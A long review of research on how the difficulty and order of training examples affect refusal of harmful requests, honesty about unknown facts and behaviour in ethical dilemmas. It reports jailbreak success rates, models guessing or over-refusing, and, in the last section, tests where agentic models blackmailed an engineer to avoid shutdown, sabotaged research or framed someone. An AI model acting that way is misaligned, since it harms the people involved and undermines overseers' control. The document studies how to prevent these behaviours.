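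Replacing the reference model, on its own, lets the trained model move much further from where it began than it could with a fixed reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight in the DPO update is only about 0.02 once the gain of its preferred response exceeds that of its rejected response by 40. A new reference model resets every gain to 0 and every weight to one half.

### Results on harmful requests

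Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B on about 7,400 pairs, with three training runs for each model and method. Other developers had already removed these models' safety training, so the models answered most harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues compared the results with those of standard DPO, which shuffles the pairs and keeps the same reference model throughout.

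On three collections of harmful prompts, harmful answers averaged 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. Five attacks succeeded an average of 37.4% of the time after standard DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. On Qwen, the attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% after Staged-Competence.

The models refused between 0% and 1.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Their accuracy on a broad knowledge test was one to three points lower than after standard DPO. However, Kumar and colleagues did not test harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment refused much more often than plain ones.

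The harmful test prompts differed from the training prompts in topic as well as wording. Requests about malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. Across the categories that were rare in training, harmful answers fell from 29.7% with standard DPO to 7.5% with Staged-Competence. Across the common categories, they fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both are reductions of about three quarters, so the benefit carried over to unfamiliar topics about as well as to familiar ones, although Kumar and colleagues stress that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare categories. All of these prompts test whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it behaves well in other kinds of situations.

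Staged-Competence also needed less data. With 75% of the pairs, it did at least as well as standard DPO did with the full set, on every collection of harmful prompts and for both models tested. With 50%, it was still better for Llama, but Qwen gave harmful answers 46% of the time, compared with 33% after standard DPO on the full set. These were single runs, and Kumar and colleagues did not train standard DPO on the smaller sets, so it is unclear how much data standard DPO needs.

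### How much of the gain comes from order

Kumar and colleagues also tested three simpler methods that each use part of Staged-Competence. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over the three collections of prompts. The last column is the average reduction compared with standard DPO, in percentage points.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
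| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | – |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 4.2 |
| Growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 9.7 |
| Curri-DPO (three buckets, new reference models) | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 4.5 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 13.6 |

The fixed order comes closest to isolating the effect of order, because it uses the same pairs as standard DPO and the same reference model throughout. It accounts for 4.2 points of the 13.6-point gain, or a little under a third. The share varies widely by model, from about two thirds for Llama to about a seventh for Qwen. Qwen's small gain from order could be due to chance, since its results after standard DPO had standard deviations of 5 to 10 points across runs.

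The growing pool produced a larger average gain, but almost all of its advantage over the fixed order came from Qwen. For Llama, it did slightly worse. It also changes more than the order, because easy pairs enter the pool early and the model sees them more often. Let $d$ be a pair's position in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Ignoring the small constant $c_0$, the pair enters the pool after a fraction $d^2$ of training. At a later point $s$, the pool contains a fraction $\sqrt{s}$ of the pairs. If every pair in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, then in a run as long as five passes through the data, the expected number of times the model sees the pair is

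$$5\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 10\,(1-d)$$

The model therefore trains on the easiest pairs about ten times each and on a pair at the 90th percentile of difficulty only once. The easier half of the dataset makes up 75% of the training, and the hardest tenth makes up 1%. With ordinary shuffling, the model would train on every pair five times.

Using a growing pool is close to leaving out the hardest pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that leaving them out was what mattered. In their experiments, models trained on only the easy pairs did about equally well whether those pairs were sorted or shuffled. Some of the growing pool's benefit may come from avoiding hard pairs. That can't be the whole explanation for Staged-Competence, though, because its hardest bucket still gets a third of the training, and the growing pool reduces the share of the hardest pairs only within each bucket.

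The effect of replacing the reference model is also hard to isolate. Staged-Competence adds both buckets and new reference models to the growing pool, and together these lowered harmful answers by another 3.9 points. But Kumar and colleagues never replaced the reference model between randomly chosen buckets. The model's separation of safe from unsafe responses jumped at the start of each stage, which they took as a sign that harder pairs provide a fresh training signal. But resetting the weights could well cause such a jump whatever pairs came next.

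The experiments also did not test hard-to-easy order or a training pool that grows in random order, the control that Wu and colleagues found so informative. They are therefore good evidence for Staged-Competence as a whole, but much weaker evidence that easy-to-hard order itself helps.

The benefit may also be small for models that already have safety training. In single runs on the original versions of the three models, 5.1% to 6.7% of answers on the hardest collection were harmful after standard DPO, compared with 3.3% to 4.9% after Staged-Competence. On the other two collections, less than 1% were harmful with either method. This left little room for improvement, so these tests can't show whether ordering the examples would help such models on more difficult prompts.

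### Order in mathematics and logic

Tasks with right answers allow cleaner tests of training order. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. They compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, with the same number of training updates for each, and tested the models on problems harder than any in training.

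No schedule was consistently better than random order. In one task, models practised chains of one to five arithmetic steps with reinforcement learning. On chains of 11 or more steps, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 44% to 87% with either order.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning creates its own curriculum, since a model learns only from easier problems until it starts to solve the harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) observed this when training a model on a mixture of multiplication problems. The model learned to multiply short numbers first, which then helped it with longer ones, although nobody had arranged the problems in order. Progress was steady only when the mixture included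 intermediate lengths. With large jumps in difficulty, progress on the hardest problems stalled for long periods, sometimes permanently. A developer may therefore gain more from including problems of intermediate difficulty than from sorting the problems by difficulty.

Strict ordering can also make a model forget. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared an even mixture of difficulties with several schedules. Some schedules moved from one difficulty level to the next, while others shifted gradually and kept some problems from every level. The table gives accuracy on problems beyond the training range in a block-stacking puzzle, a number puzzle and competition mathematics.

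| Schedule | Block stacking | Number puzzle | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 5.3% | 9.2% | 25.7% |
| Strict easy-to-hard | 0.7% | 12.6% | 25.6% |
| Gradual, first setting | 7.3% | 7.3% | 26.5% |
| Gradual, second setting | 0.7% | 19.2% | 27.6% |

After strict easy-to-hard training, the model solved only 46% of the easiest block-stacking problems, compared with 98% after training on the even mixture. The gradual schedules could do much better than the even mixture, but the best setting for one puzzle did worse than the even mixture on the other. A developer would therefore have to find the right setting for each task, and reporting only the best setting will exaggerate the benefit of ordering.

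*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found a similar trade-off in logic problems. Models did best on the difficulty they had practised most recently, so easy-to-hard order favoured hard problems and the reverse order favoured easy ones. An even mixture of difficulties worked better overall than either order. This suggests that ending refusal training with disguised requests could weaken a model's handling of blunt ones, though nobody appears to have tested it.

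Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) got more positive results in *Level Up*. They sorted school word problems by difficulty using a series of increasingly strong models. A problem belonged to a level if every model at or above that level solved it and every weaker one failed. They trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kinds of problems in different orders. Easy-to-hard order beat random order, and in two of the main experiments hard-to-easy order did worse than random. Training budgets were modest, one of the conditions under which Wu and colleagues also found a benefit. Discarding problems that did not fit the levels may have helped too, by removing those that weak models solved by luck or that strong models unexpectedly failed.

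In reinforcement learning, a curriculum can also adjust to the model as it trains. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, repeatedly measured how often a model solved each problem and trained it on those within a chosen range of pass rates. Training only on medium-difficulty problems gave 64.5% accuracy on school word problems. Working up from easier problems to a moderately hard range gave 65.9%, but continuing to a still harder range lowered accuracy to 64.1%. These differences are small, and each figure is an average over three runs. The range also determines which problems the model sees, so the experiment doesn't test order alone.

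### Whether order matters more for stronger models

Kumar and colleagues compared standard DPO with Staged-Competence on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Staged-Competence lowered the share of harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 29 for the largest. Attack success fell by 5 points for the smallest model and by 26 to 27 for the other two.

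Staged-Competence's advantage grows with model size mostly because standard DPO gives worse results for larger models. Harmful answers stayed between 2% and 8% at every size after Staged-Competence, but after standard DPO they rose from less than 10% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest. The smallest model therefore had little room to improve, though the proportional reduction also grew with size, from less than half to almost nine tenths.

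The comparison used a single run for each size and method, and the models differed in more than size. One developer had removed the safety training from the two smaller models, and a different developer had removed it from the largest, perhaps more thoroughly. In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B each improved by only about 8 points, less than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the large gain for Qwen3 8B may come from something peculiar to that version of the model rather than from its size.

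Other studies do not show order becoming more useful as models grow. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit at any size they tried. In pretraining, the benefit can even shrink as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that one ordering raised scores on one kind of grammatical question by about 9 points on average. The gains were largest for models of 14 to 70 million parameters, and there was no gain at 410 million. However, all of these models are tiny by current standards, and most other grammatical tests showed no such benefit.

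For SFT, it isn't even clear whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order works better. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* trained three models on 20,000 mathematics problems sorted by the number of reasoning steps. On school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9% after hard-to-easy training, 62.5% after random order and 60.4% after easy-to-hard. On competition problems, Gemma 3 4B scored 19.5% after hard-to-easy training, 21.7% after random order and 25.8% after easy-to-hard. The researchers conclude that the best order depends on the model's ability, the task and the measure of difficulty. But the three models come from different families, so their results may differ for reasons other than ability. Each test also had only 512 problems, which gives a single score a standard error of about two points.

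Matching the ranking to the model may matter more than model size. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained on pairs ranked by 3-billion-parameter models than on pairs ranked by models of its own size. A curriculum designed for a weaker model can apparently be reused, but with some loss in performance.

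## Honesty and training on facts a model does not know

Honesty means saying what one believes, even if it is wrong, and admitting what one does not know. A witness who guesses the right date and presents it as a memory is accurate but not honest. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides honesty in language models into two abilities, recognising the limits of one's knowledge and giving answers that reflect them. Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually count it as knowing a fact if it can give the right answer when asked.

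In this section, a hard example is a question whose answer the model does not know. More reasoning can help with a hard mathematics problem, but it rarely supplies a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthplace, so the honest response is often "I don't know". The right response depends on what the model knows, because "I don't know" would be dishonest from a model that has the answer.

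### Four levels of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked out which facts were hard for PaLM 2-S, an older Google model. They asked the model each question using ten prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the results to sort the questions into four levels.

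| Level | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

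They then used SFT to train the model on questions with their true answers, varying the share of Unknown facts while keeping the training set the same size. The test questions were about other facts, so a drop in test accuracy meant that the model had stopped giving correct answers it could have given before. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, a word that also covers any false statement a model makes up.

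The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything and the Unknown examples had done clear damage. A linear formula fitted the results well:

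$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the whole training set made up of Known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the same for Unknown examples. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4.2 percentage points. When a model was trained on such a set, accuracy did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

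The damage also extended to seven kinds of question not in the training data, though the coefficient for Unknown facts was smaller, at −3.0. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one level at a time. The last column of the table covers only test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly.

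| Training facts | Accuracy at the peak | After 50 passes | HighlyKnown test facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on the easiest facts, mainly because it raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts from 60.1% to 69.9%. Facts of intermediate difficulty, as measured for the model itself, therefore gave the best result. But a developer may not need to select these facts, since the natural mixture did equally well when training stopped at peak accuracy.

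These figures measure accuracy, not honesty. Every training example had a confident answer, so none of them taught the model to admit ignorance.

### One question, two lessons

When asked "Where is Benedict located?", PaLM 2-S gave guesses such as Louisiana and New Mexico. The dataset's answer is Hubbard County. A developer could train the model on that answer, which would teach it to state facts it doesn't know, or on "I don't know", which would teach it to admit ignorance. The question is equally hard either way, so its difficulty doesn't determine which habit the model learns.

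Suppose the training set has 1,000 such questions and their true answers are spread evenly over 200 places. A model that has no information about the answers can at best give each place a probability of 1/200, for an average loss of $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. It can reduce the loss further only by memorising the facts one by one. Until it has done so, it learns to respond to an unfamiliar question with a plausible place name. If the training answer to all 1,000 questions is instead "I don't know", the model can bring the loss close to 0 by learning a single response.

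Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that models learn such a "blind guess" from unfamiliar training examples and fall back on it when a new question is unfamiliar. In one test, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar ones and C for the other half. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

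They also trained the model on trivia in three ways:

- With true answers throughout, it gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly gave that response instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers, but not matched to the unfamiliar questions, it gave that response about equally often however familiar the question was.

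The third version is an important control. It shows that the model learns to recognise its own ignorance only if the admissions of ignorance in its training data, however many there are, are attached to the questions it can't answer.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same change on a training set that was half Unknown examples. They report how many test questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right. The shares of all test questions below are calculated from those figures.

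| Response to Unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, at the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", at the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answer, after 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", after 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, the new responses prevented about five wrong answers for every right one. The loss of right answers resembles over-refusal, since the model now sometimes claims not to know things it could have answered. Further training no longer increased the number of wrong answers.

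In reinforcement learning, the reward decides which lesson a hard question teaches. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

When "I don't know" scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only if $p$, the probability of a correct answer, was above 60%, and the model learned to decline unfamiliar questions. It learned to guess instead when "I don't know" scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, because a guess could never score lower.

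Reward models can learn the same behaviour. Kang and colleagues trained one on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which contained true statements unfamiliar to the Llama-based reward model, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. A second reward model, trained on samples from Llama, gave such claims lower scores because the unfamiliar claims in those samples were mostly false. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plots of books and films, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

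All these tests used new questions from the same source as the training questions. They show that what the models learned extends to other unfamiliar facts, but not that it extends to other kinds of honesty.

### Forgetting and guessing

A model that gives a wrong answer after learning new facts may have picked up a habit of guessing, which is a failure of honesty, or it may have forgotten a fact it used to know, which is a failure of accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues favoured guessing as the explanation, but later experiments suggest that much of the lost accuracy on known facts comes from forgetting.

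In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

To find the cause, they taught the model about invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. In both cases the model learned to answer confidently about places it had never seen, so if a habit of guessing were the cause, the damage should have been similar. But after a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece could make the model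 place Milan in Greece as well.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's knowledge as a store in which each subject has a vector, or key, and similar names have similar keys. When the model learns a new fact, the disturbance to an old one is

$$\text{disturbance} = \eta \times A \times \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ depends on the two answers, and the last term measures how much the two keys overlap. The model forgets the old fact when the accumulated disturbances outweigh the lead that the right answer had over its rivals. Facts the model knows less firmly have a smaller lead, so they should suffer more. They did: in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and by 13 on HighlyKnown ones.

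Most of this damage can be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of a copy saved early in training. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by only about 2 points.

This is consistent with the work of Kang and colleagues, who studied how a model responds to questions it could never answer, because a model can forget some facts and also learn to guess about others. But it means a rise in wrong answers after training on hard facts is not, by itself, evidence that the model has become less honest.

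The mixture and order of the facts also matter. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught a small model the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about people it knew and people it didn't. When all the examples of one type, such as birth years, were about unknown people, the model's accuracy on that type of question fell by more than half for people it knew. Even a few unknown facts did severe damage when they were the only examples of their type, but they did much less when the training set also included known facts of that type.

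The damage depended more on similar wording than on similar meaning. Performance fell by 16.6% on reasoning questions that used similar words but asked something different, and by only 6.7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. A model that learns a bad habit from hard facts may therefore show it in unrelated tasks with similar wording.

Dang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by ending training with known facts. When these made up a fifth of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples in shuffled order worked clearly less well, so the order itself matters, and the result favours finishing with easy examples.

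### Honesty lost and recovered

Ordinary fine-tuning can reduce honesty even when it isn't meant to teach new facts. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model was more likely to make up answers to unanswerable questions. They then trained it on examples of honest responses, and its honesty on one test recovered substantially within 60 parameter updates.

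Such a fast recovery suggests that the model still encoded the limits of its knowledge. Shi and colleagues checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even when they had been trained on the original model.

The behavioural recovery is less clear. The next table compares the fine-tuned model, the same model after honesty training, and the same model after selected neurons are reset to their original values and then adjusted. The F1 score rises when a model refuses unanswerable questions and falls when it refuses answerable ones. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

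| Test | Fine-tuned: F1 | Gap | Honesty training: F1 | Gap | Neurons reset: F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 | 23.3 | 68.6 | 20.9 | 68.3 | 17.6 |
| Non-existent concepts | 35.5 | 13.8 | 68.3 | 8.9 | 71.9 | 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 | 17.1 | 71.2 | 32.5 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 68.5 | 50.1 | 80.4 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 | 51.1 | 64.5 | 50.8 | 69.4 | 59.8 |

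A model that refuses every question gets an F1 score of 66.7 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable. Honesty training nearly doubled the F1 score on non-existent concepts, to 68.3, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank to 9 points, so the model had probably learned to refuse almost everything on that test. On RefuNQ the gap nearly doubled, which is a real improvement. Resetting neurons widened the gap on four of the five tests and kept HotpotQA accuracy at 30.3%, compared with 27.1% after honesty training.

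Shi and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the honesty examples. But if the model can already tell what it doesn't know, honesty training mainly has to bring out that ability, and a few clear examples may be enough.

### Tests further from the training data

HonestyBench tests whether a model's confidence remains informative on unfamiliar datasets. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) built it from ten sets of factual questions, five for training and five held out. They froze the original model and trained small additions that produce a confidence score before the model answers.

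The researchers first train the additions to predict how often 20 sampled answers agree with the model's top answer, which requires no answer key. They then train the additions on a small number of questions for which they have checked the model's answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Each figure is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher confidence score than one it gets wrong, so random scores would give 50%.

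| Source of the confidence score | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sampled answers, no training | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| Training on 1,000 checked questions | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Training on agreement, then 1,000 checked questions | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Training on about 560,000 checked questions | 86.2% | 85.8% |

The trained scores worked as well on the held-out datasets as on the familiar ones. But the held-out questions have the same format, and most questions in both groups come from Wikipedia. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, differs more from the training data. The two-stage method did better there than training on checked questions alone, even when that training used all 560,000 of them. Learning from the model's own consistency seems to carry over better than learning which answers were right on particular datasets.

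HonestyBench measures only a separate score, so a model could do well on it and still state falsehoods. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested what models tell the user. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models occasionally answer such questions truthfully, which shows that they have the knowledge. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that an honest answer could mention.

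The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on conversations unrelated to censored topics. In the version they chose for the main test, the user asks whether the model's previous response, which was either deceptive or ordinary, was "fully honest and unbiased", and the model answers truthfully. Across ten answers per question, the 8-billion-parameter model revealed 26% of the facts about censored topics before this training and 73% afterwards. Since the training contained none of these facts, the model must already have known them.

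This is a much bigger change of situation than a new set of trivia questions, and it tests honesty when earlier training pushes the model towards a false answer. But part of the improvement may have little to do with honesty. Training on Alpaca, a standard set of general instructions and responses, also made the models more truthful, though less so than honesty training did. Any fine-tuning might weaken the censorship. However, the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca's responses with ones from DeepSeek, another censored model, so the content or style of the responses seems to matter too. These comparisons between training sets used only ten questions.

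Alpaca had a different effect in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 2.6 points on facts it had known well. The same kind of data can apparently make a model more likely to disclose its knowledge while slightly reducing that knowledge.

Neither Ni and colleagues nor Casademunt and colleagues compared easy and hard honesty examples. Researchers could test the effect of difficulty directly by training one model to admit blatant deceptions and another to admit subtle ones, then comparing how truthful the two models are under pressure.

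### What changes with a stronger model

A stronger model knows more facts, which changes the correct training response to some questions as well as their difficulty. Suppose a weak model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and a developer labels the other 400 "I don't know". A stronger model can answer the same 600 and 200 more. If the developer reuses the labels, half of the "I don't know" examples train the stronger model to deny knowledge it has. Honesty data therefore needs new labels for each model, unlike mathematics problems, whose answers are the same for every model.

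It is less clear whether stronger models lose less accuracy from learning unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on well-known facts fell by 11 to 12 points in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, slightly less than in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Dang and colleagues found larger drops in larger models. When one type of fact was wholly unknown, accuracy on that type fell by about half in models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, by 81% in one with 8 billion and by 74% in one with 32 billion. They trained the larger models for fewer passes and at a lower learning rate, so the results are not directly comparable across sizes, but this gentler training is unlikely to explain the larger drops.

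A model's strength also helps more with some kinds of ignorance than others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models of many sizes on coding requests that no one could fulfil. When the request was impossible in theory, the rate of made-up answers fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. When the request involved a plausible but non-existent software package, supposedly from one of two public collections, even the largest models made something up 85% of the time. A model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, but it has to notice a gap in its own knowledge to recognise that a package doesn't exist.

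The HonestyBench results suggest that training can partly make up for differences in model strength. With only 1,000 checked questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a better confidence score on the familiar datasets (79.3%) than the 7-billion-parameter one (73.4%). With the two-stage method, both reached 84.4%.

If MaybeKnown facts are the most useful for every model, a stronger model would learn most from more obscure facts than a weaker one would, as in the 85 percent rule. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show whether the most useful level of familiarity changes as models get stronger.

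## Ethical dilemmas and trick questions as training data

Most of the hard examples discussed so far resembled the tests. Training on disguised requests or unfamiliar facts helped models handle more of the same. Developers can't foresee every situation a model will face, so hard examples would be more valuable if they also improved behaviour in different kinds of situation. Researchers have tried this with ethical dilemmas, in which values conflict, and with trick questions, in which the obvious reading is wrong.

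### Advice on users' dilemmas

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published tests in which models faced fictional dilemmas while acting on their own. In one, a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company is about to shut it down, and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would prevent such behaviour. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

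The researchers first used SFT on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, keeping only responses in which Claude passed up the chance to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. They then kept this kind of scenario but had Claude write new responses with extra instructions to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and avoid deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about the ethics of the choice, and training on them lowered the rate to 3%. The result was similar when every training set had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

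The researchers also built a very different dataset, called "difficult advice", in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Typically, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid says that attackers are exploiting the time it takes people to approve defensive measures. Automatic defences would be faster, but they once cut off 47,000 customers by accident. Claude declines to choose a threshold for automatic action. It suggests finding out what caused the earlier accident, then automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

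| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of near-test scenarios, with about 1/28 of the tokens. It also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The test situation was very different from the training data, which had the model giving advice in a chat rather than acting on its own with tools.

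The advice data may be efficient partly because its responses are better. Claude rewrote them in an extra step that Kutasov and colleagues do not describe for the near-test data. A fairer comparison would put both sets of responses through the same process.

### The six-step pipeline

Kutasov and colleagues based the advice data on Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how the model should think and behave. The process has six steps:

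1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response, using temporary instructions that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
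6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

The researchers then left out steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. Without step 6, it was 19%, almost as high as before training.

The model trained without step 6 still saw hard dilemmas, so hard prompts alone weren't enough. One likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 4 had written the first responses itself, so it had little new to learn from them until they were rewritten.

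### Whether the dilemmas needed to be difficult

None of the training sets that Kutasov and colleagues describe used easy dilemmas, so the improvement could come from the careful reasoning in the responses or the range of topics. It might have been just as large with simpler problems. The prompt-rewriting step doesn't settle this, because it mainly made prompts more natural and varied. To test whether difficulty matters, researchers could replace half the dilemmas with questions that have an obvious answer, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and give them equally thoughtful responses. They would also need to measure how often the model fails on each prompt.

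An experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing difficulty. The researchers added an instruction to the near-test scenarios that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This instruction makes misbehaviour more likely, so the scenarios are harder in the sense that the model fails more often. Training on well-behaved responses to scenarios with the instruction lowered misalignment more than training without it. But the researchers give no figure for the extra benefit, and the model may simply have learned to ignore instructions to be ruthless.

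In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning prompts with harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, along with longer and more varied background instructions. The model then improved slightly faster on the blackmail test and similar tests, which they attribute to the greater diversity. However, some of the new instructions described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. This probably made those requests harder to refuse, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of variety.

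In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI separated the effect of hard prompts from the effect of the reward. They generated realistic conversations in 12 areas, including health, law and education, and aimed for challenging cases with competing values, conflicting interests, adversarial framing or uncertain facts. Each case had its own criteria for a good response, based on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these cases, then compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on only the usual data.

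The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. The researchers then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. Out of ten representative tests, this model improved significantly on none, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven.

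The result from Jagadeesh and colleagues agrees with Anthropic's finding that hard prompts do little when the training signal doesn't reward good judgement. It doesn't show whether the prompts had to be hard, because the researchers did not apply the successful reward to easy ones.

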